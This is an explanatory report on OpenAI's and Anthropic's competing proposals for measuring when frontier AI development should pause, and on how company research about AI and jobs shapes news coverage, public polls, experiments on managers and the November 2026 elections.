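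A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure this. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next fragment of a word a probability of 50%, its perplexity on that fragment is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and researchers average this over many fragments. They often report the logarithm of the average instead, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better prediction. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and before later stages that reward it for good answers.

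The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures, which come from the company's unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7). OpenAI's models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics by the time the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but objected that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the numbers he used. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic calculates.

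| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among the companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model by Anthropic's index. Kaplan added that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. He also feared that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

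OpenAI would gain from its own proposal. It has tracked the measure since at least 2019, and every company would test itself on its own private code, so nobody could rank the companies or easily check their figures. The Rupture Brief found that neither OpenAI essay mentions an outside verifier. OpenAI also says that pausing the training of its best models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a shared limit would hold back its rivals too. A limit on loss would favour whichever company gets the most from reinforcement learning. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 at almost the same loss, while three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gained 10. However, those models are too old to show who would benefit now.

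However, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks OpenAI for publishing the figures at a real disadvantage to itself, and quotes Pachocki's admission that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

Anthropic prefers to use several measures at once. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan would also track general capability. Anthropic already collects these figures, so its rivals would have to catch up, and it also calculates the index Kaplan used to compare OpenAI's models. A company that tracks several measures also has more room to argue about which one should make it stop.

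Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, which would make its figures harder to distort but would not make them public. When the testing nonprofit METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the report relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see.

Kaplan's main objection holds even if Anthropic benefits from it. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its first reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a mathematics olympiad qualifying exam, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, so the evidence for a difference does not depend on Anthropic's index. His objection about manipulation also holds, but it applies equally to an index, since a company can train its models for the tests. His warning that companies would turn to riskier training is an untested prediction. He also describes Pachocki as proposing limits based on "loss and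 other measurements", and good additional measurements would resolve much of the disagreement.

OpenAI's case for a shared limit also holds whatever its motives, because a company that stops alone loses customers to the others, as Anthropic had argued about slowing automation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives a reason to distrust both yardsticks, because no existing measure guarantees that one more point always means the same improvement. For example, o1's gain of 15.5 points over GPT-4o was not necessarily twice as large an improvement as a gain of 7 or 8.

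It is harder to say who would enforce the limit. OpenAI has said it will work with other companies on voluntary standards "with or without government support", which is close to what Yew and Judge describe. In June, though, Altman and Pachocki had called for an international body able to slow development, according to The Decoder. Brockman, who signed the November proposal, is also a major donor to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had raised a similar conflict in April, when OpenAI published its ideas for taxes and a public wealth fund. He told Fortune he hoped the company would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

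The November proposal would do little for workers who fear displacement, because it limits how far AI may exceed human ability. An agent that answers customers' calls as well as a person does is well below that limit. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", but the measure Pachocki proposed in November tracks prediction rather than automation. Of the measures the two companies have put forward, only Anthropic's figure for AI's share of AI research shows how much work machines have taken over, and it covers the staff of one company.

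## News coverage, polls and experiments on public expectations

A company's report on AI and jobs can change what the public expects only if people hear about it and believe it. Hardly anyone reads the reports themselves, and most people who hear of them do so through a headline and a few paragraphs in the news.

### How British outlets covered AI in 2018

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a Reuters Institute study from before ChatGPT, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. Industry also supplied about a third of the sources, more than any other group and almost twice as many as universities.

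The researchers concluded that the coverage often amplified "self-interested assertions" about AI's value. It treated AI as a private commercial matter and left little room for public action. This is mostly agenda-setting. An article about a new phone with AI in it may be accurate, but it takes up space an editor could have given to an article about call-centre staff.

The researchers counted articles and sources but did not survey readers, so their figures can't show what readers came to believe. Coverage has also changed since 2018, when much of the news about AI was about gadgets and companies had not begun to publish studies of how their chatbots were affecting office work.

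### One report in July 2026

On July 23, 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, reported that 49% of Americans were "very concerned" about AI's role in the economy. Google released its ATLAS study the same day, and Tiku presented the two together as an example of the audience that corporate research can attract.

In the study, Google's economists limited their reassurance about white-collar jobs to the evidence "in ATLAS", which left out companies' paid use of Google's AI.

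The headline of Axios' *Google* (2026) described AI adoption at work as broad and automation as limited, which was a fair summary. Lower down, Axios told readers that the study left out Google's business tools and that including them might have shown more automation. Scott Strand, one of the lead economists, said Google keeps no logs for those products, so using them "wasn't even an option for us". Axios wrongly reported that the average worker uses AI for 21% of tasks, since that figure describes occupations, not workers.

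Strand rounded his numbers for Axios, from 68% of occupations to 70% and from 88% of employment to 90%, so the rounded figures can be used to trace the interview's spread abroad. By the early hours of July 24, InternetUA's *Дослідження Google* (2026) had repeated them under the same headline in Ukrainian. The site had taken them from a Ukrainian news agency, which had taken them from Axios. Both outlets also repeated the warning about business tools.

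*谷歌发布AI职场研究报告* (2026), published on the Chinese finance site 金融界, said Google's report clearly states that there is no evidence AI is causing large-scale replacement of white-collar jobs. Google had said only that its own data did not support a prediction of such replacement. The article made this limited finding general by dropping the reference to Google's data and turning the prediction into a statement about the present. It also mentioned none of the gaps in the data. According to a note at the bottom, the article was generated by AI.

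Ars Technica's *Despite AI hype, Google's data shows workers aren't automating themselves away* (2026) made a smaller cut with a similar effect. It quoted Google's sentence with an ellipsis in place of the words "in ATLAS". The article had just explained that the researchers looked at how workers use Gemini, so a careful reader could still have worked out the limit.

*Global Studies Show Companies Use AI for Collaboration Not Automation*, from the payments-industry publication PYMNTS, has the least accurate headline. PYMNTS paired Google's study with another released the same day and wrote that AI was changing how people work "rather than putting them out of a job". But Google could not see companies' own automated systems.

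Other outlets were more careful. TechInformed, a trade site, explained the 21% correctly. *谷歌研究：AI目前更多是在辅助员工 而非取代员工* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, pointed out that the question matters a great deal to Google's parent company, and that some AI firms had recently switched from talking about layoffs to talking about productivity. It added that the study could not show whether firms would hire fewer graduates. The headline of Nitzberg's (2026) article for Fox Business, *Google launches global study of millions of AI chats*, took no position on jobs.

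LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, noted that the data was Google's own, about its own product, that nobody had audited it, and that it left out paid business use. Yet the summary points above the article included the claim that AI "amplifies human work rather than replacing it", so someone who read only the summary would have got Google's conclusion without LeadDev's doubts.

All the outlets that took a position reported the conclusion, but only some of them reported the limits. None of the nine articles invented anything, and they are not a representative sample of the world's press.

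Anthropic's index had received similar coverage in January. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) opened with the claim that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs "instead of putting people out of work". That claim was also based on usage data, from a sample of two million conversations with Claude.

Research from outside companies also produces reassuring headlines. Brookings presented its work with the Budget Lab at Yale as showing no AI jobs apocalypse "for now". Its researchers had a better basis for the claim because they used employment data. Editors may like headlines that contradict a popular fear, regardless of who did the research.

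Alarming headlines were just as easy to find that month. Ten days before Google's report, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence letter warning of possible "large-scale job displacement". ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) noted that some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also signed it. So a newspaper reader in July 2026 could have received both warning and reassurance from people at Google. *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI* (2026), a guide from the American research organisation Equitable Growth, criticises headlines for painting "extreme and dissonant pictures" and adds that few scientific papers make predictions about employment.

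### What Americans expect

The 49% in Pew's July poll can't show how people reacted to Google's report, because Pew had finished interviewing its 3,554 respondents on July 12. *Americans’ evaluations of the economy remain negative* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) also reports that AI came sixth among the eight economic concerns on the list. More respondents were very concerned about healthcare (69%), food and consumer goods (66%), housing (64%), petrol (56%) and electricity (54%), and fewer about people being unable to find work (44%).

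The question was also broad, so a respondent worried about "the role of AI in the economy" might have had jobs in mind, or the cost of electricity for data centres, or a stock-market bubble. Pew had not asked it before, so there are no earlier results to compare. In the poll, 53% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. That 8-point gap was smaller than the 28-point gap on people being unable to find work.

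Pew has also asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share who say they are more concerned.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
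| 30 to 49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50 to 64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Almost all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and before Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google started publishing studies of how people use their products at work. The total has hardly moved since 2023, but the age pattern has reversed. Concern has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64.

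Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. The share who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In each year, only 5% expected more jobs. Among people under 30, the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. They make up about a fifth of American adults, so their 12-point rise accounts for roughly 2.4 of the 7 points, about a third of the change.

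The share of people aged 50 to 64 who expected fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while the share who said they were more concerned than excited fell. Many of them will retire well before the 20 years are up, so they can expect large job losses without feeling personally threatened. The two questions measure different things, and a company might improve people's feelings about its product without changing what they think it will do to employment.

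Other polls had similar results. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on an Economist/YouGov poll from May, in which 71% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 51% were pessimistic about its effects on society and 25% were optimistic. Equitable Growth cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 52% of workers were worried about AI in the workplace and 36% were hopeful.

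### Whether the polls count against corporate influence

More Americans expect job losses now than in 2024, which suggests that AI companies either can't set public expectations at will or don't want people to feel that their jobs are safe. TechRadar concluded from Pew's figures that technology leaders' attempts to calm fears about jobs had not been very effective.

The polls rule out the strongest version of the claim but not weaker ones, partly because the companies have sent differing messages. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Dario Amodei suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Pew interviewed people for its question on jobs later that month. Anyone who had heard Amodei and believed him would have told Pew they expected fewer jobs, so a rise in the share of people giving that answer could even reflect a company's influence.

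The polls and the companies' studies also cover different periods. Pew asks about the next 20 years, Google described two weeks in April 2026, and Anthropic's Peter McCrory forecast a single year. A person could accept everything Google and McCrory wrote and still expect far fewer jobs by 2046. To find out whether the reassurance works, a pollster would also have to ask about the next year or two.

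A trend also cannot show what people would have thought without the companies' reports, because Americans had many other reasons to become gloomier. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions on one day in April, and that both cited their investment in AI. Few readers would have distinguished cutting staff to pay for AI from replacing staff with AI. Young adults, whose views changed most, are also the group for whom economists outside the companies have found weaker hiring, so they may be judging by their own job applications rather than by the companies' reports.

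Expert optimism has not spread to the public either. In the 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web describes, 56% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The media often quote AI experts, so if hearing from them were enough to change people's minds, the gap should have been smaller.

Polls are a poor way of detecting agenda-setting, because the pollster chooses the question. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference. The National Association of Manufacturers also chose to address the number of jobs in 1954. Someone who expects as many jobs as before, but with lower pay and software setting the pace of work, would have to choose "not much difference". Pew's poll therefore measures what people expect to happen to the number of jobs, but can't show whether another question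 would matter more to them.

Anthropic now runs its own opinion polls. Its Public Record survey found that Americans were eager for AI's benefits, feared the disruption it might bring, and wanted the companies that build it to be accountable. Views of AI differed little by party, region or education, consistent with the small party gap Pew found. The results are not especially flattering to Anthropic, but if journalists come to rely on the survey, a company that sells AI will be supplying figures on both what the technology does and what the public thinks about it.

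### Managers who watched a two-minute video

Experiments can answer the question that polls can't, because researchers control who sees a message. In a Melbourne Institute working paper, *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested two opposite messages on managers. They used an online panel to recruit people who supervised at least one employee, half in the United States and half in Britain. In November 2025, a computer randomly assigned 1,995 of them to different two-minute videos.

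Forty per cent of the managers saw a neutral video about AI companies, with facts such as where they have their headquarters. Thirty per cent saw a summary of research on how AI raises productivity, and the other 30% saw one on how it could displace workers. The same narrator read all three scripts. The managers then said whether they would adopt AI in their teams, whether they would argue for it at work, and how many staff they planned to have.

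Managers who saw the video about displacement scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower on adopting AI and arguing for it than those who saw the neutral video. Merritt and colleagues found that about two in three managers in the displacement group scored below the neutral group's average. They note that similar experiments on climate change, immigration and redistribution produced much smaller effects.

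The video about productivity had almost no effect on average. More than 70% of the managers already had a positive view of AI before they saw any video, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers. The video did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

A warning about job losses therefore made the product harder to sell to these managers. Such warnings may still appeal to investors and to chief executives, who often hope that AI will reduce labour costs. If so, a speech by the head of an AI company could attract the executives who buy its software but put off the managers who have to make it work.

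Managers who saw the displacement video also planned for slightly fewer staff than the neutral group did. The difference was 0.2 standard deviations, which put 58% of them below the neutral group's average. This is a small example of a forecast contributing to the outcome it predicts. The managers also planned to use less AI, so they were not planning to replace workers with it. They seem to have become more cautious about everything. The effect on staffing came mainly from the American managers, although the difference between the countries was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the managers' circumstances.

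Merritt and colleagues measured managers' intentions in a single online survey, a few minutes after the managers watched a video. Those intentions may not have lasted until the managers next set a budget, and nobody checked whether they bought less software or hired fewer people in 2026. The panel's members are also more comfortable with technology than most people.

The displacement video drew partly on the exposure paper that OpenAI's researchers first released in 2023, so a seller's own research contributed to the message that put managers off the product. This suggests that company research does not always reassure people, but the experiment's researchers, not OpenAI, wrote the script and chose which other findings to include.

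### Workers who learned about automation

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, got a different result in three earlier survey experiments, which she reported in 2019 in *No Rage Against the Machines*. She told American workers about automation's present and future effects on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change what they wanted the government to do about welfare, immigration or trade.

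In an experiment published in 2021, Karen Jeffrey found that rhetoric also shapes how people's policy preferences respond to the prospect of automation. Whether facts about job losses change opinions may therefore depend on how they are presented, and a company or a union that chose its words well might change opinions that Zhang's information did not.

The three sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different outcomes. Zhang changed what workers expected, which is what sellers first try to do with a white paper. She could not change their views on welfare and trade, which people usually form over many years and which often depend on the party they support. Merritt and colleagues asked managers about their own decisions on a technology they had used for only a year or two. Most people have weaker commitments on that subject than on immigration.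 Even so, neither video changed how willing managers were to argue at work for hiring people or against layoffs, a result much closer to Zhang's.

The effect of news also depends on what people already expect. The managers began as optimists, so the bad news surprised them and the good news did not. The American public in 2026 is already pessimistic, with 71% expecting fewer jobs. If the public also responds mainly to surprising news, another warning would change few minds, and credible reassurance might change more. This prediction rests on one experiment on managers and has not yet been tested on the general public.

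### The experiment nobody has run

Few experiments on automation use messages that sellers published, and few vary whether people know who paid for the message. Merritt and colleagues wrote their own scripts and used the same narrator for all of them. This suited their purpose, but their results can't show how managers would have reacted to the same facts from Google or a trade union.

Google's report would be good material for such a test. Researchers could show people one of four versions of a short summary, varying whether it named Google as the source and whether it mentioned that the data left out companies' paid use of AI. Participants would then say how many jobs they expected AI to eliminate, and a survey a month later would show whether any effect had worn off.

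Suppose the summary without Google's name lowered the share of people expecting fewer jobs from 71% to 66%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop against a control group that saw nothing, the researchers would need about 1,350 people in each group, or 6,750 for the control group and the four versions. That is more than Merritt and colleagues had, but a company or foundation that already pays for national surveys could easily recruit that many.

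The result would help settle the argument over how to protect readers. If people discount the report heavily when they see Google's name, then disclosure protects them and journalists should make the source obvious. If they discount it only when they learn what the data leave out, then disclosing who paid is not enough, and it matters more to tell them that business products are missing. LeadDev told its readers about both Google's role and the missing products. Google's name could also make people trust the report more, since many of them will know that Google has information nobody else has.

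### People who work with AI every day

Insiders see the products before the public does and hear more of the companies' own talk about them, so their expectations are a rough test of how close contact with a company shapes people's views. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, interviewed 53 people in depth and examined records of how staff used its coding tool. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reported that the engineers found themselves more productive but worried about losing skills, working less with colleagues and losing their jobs, and that one spoke of coming to work to "put myself out of a job".

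Amodei had made his forecast about entry-level jobs a few months earlier, so some of the engineers' worry may have come from him. They also watched the tool do their own work every day, which is a good reason to worry regardless of what management says. In addition, people who expect AI to have large effects are more likely to apply to Anthropic. Anthropic surveyed only its own staff and could not separate these explanations. It would help to survey similar engineers at companies that sell no AI, and to ask new recruits the same questions in their first week and a year later.

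Anthropic's surveys of its customers show that heavy AI use does not make people consistently more optimistic or more pessimistic. In a study of 81,000 Claude users, the people whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about losing their jobs, as were early-career users. In Anthropic's June 2026 survey, the people who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their jobs, even though they expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year.

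Both findings can be true, because working faster is different from delegating more. A translator who now finishes a day's work in two hours may fear that clients will need fewer translators. A small business owner who hands the bookkeeping to Claude gets rid of a chore and has no such reason to worry. Those who delegate more may also include many managers, whose jobs already involve delegating.

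Anthropic published both results, though it would have had reason to publish only the June one if its sole aim were to reassure. Journalists can still tell opposite stories about how AI affects its users' confidence, depending on which result they quote.

### The November 2026 elections

Votes are a harder test than opinion polls, because campaigns on each side spend money to win them and the result has consequences. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates in both parties had campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. On November 3 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done badly and groups favouring safety rules had done well.

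That is some evidence against the idea that money can buy the public's agreement, but it is weaker than it looks, because Transformer also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In a year when one party wins by wide margins, many candidates win or lose for reasons unrelated to who supported them. Anthropic also funded the groups favouring safety rules, so the contest was partly among firms and investors who sell AI but disagree about regulation.

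The local votes on data centres come closer to testing a particular message. Meta and Build American AI had campaigned for data centres, and Meta's advertisements promised jobs. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centres, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B, a news organisation that covers Black communities.

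Voters may not have believed the promise of jobs, or they may have believed it and cared more about something else. The opponents Capital B describes talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, and in Pew's July poll more Americans were very concerned about the price of electricity than about AI's role in the economy. The advertisements promised jobs building and running data centres. That promise was not about automation, and voters were not asked whether software would replace office workers.

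The ballot measures could still help researchers estimate the advertising's effect. Some of the places that voted will have seen far more of it than others, and the companies that sell advertising space keep records of where campaigns ran. Researchers could compare the vote in heavily targeted towns with the vote in similar towns that saw few advertisements. The difference would show how many votes the message about jobs won, even where the industry lost.
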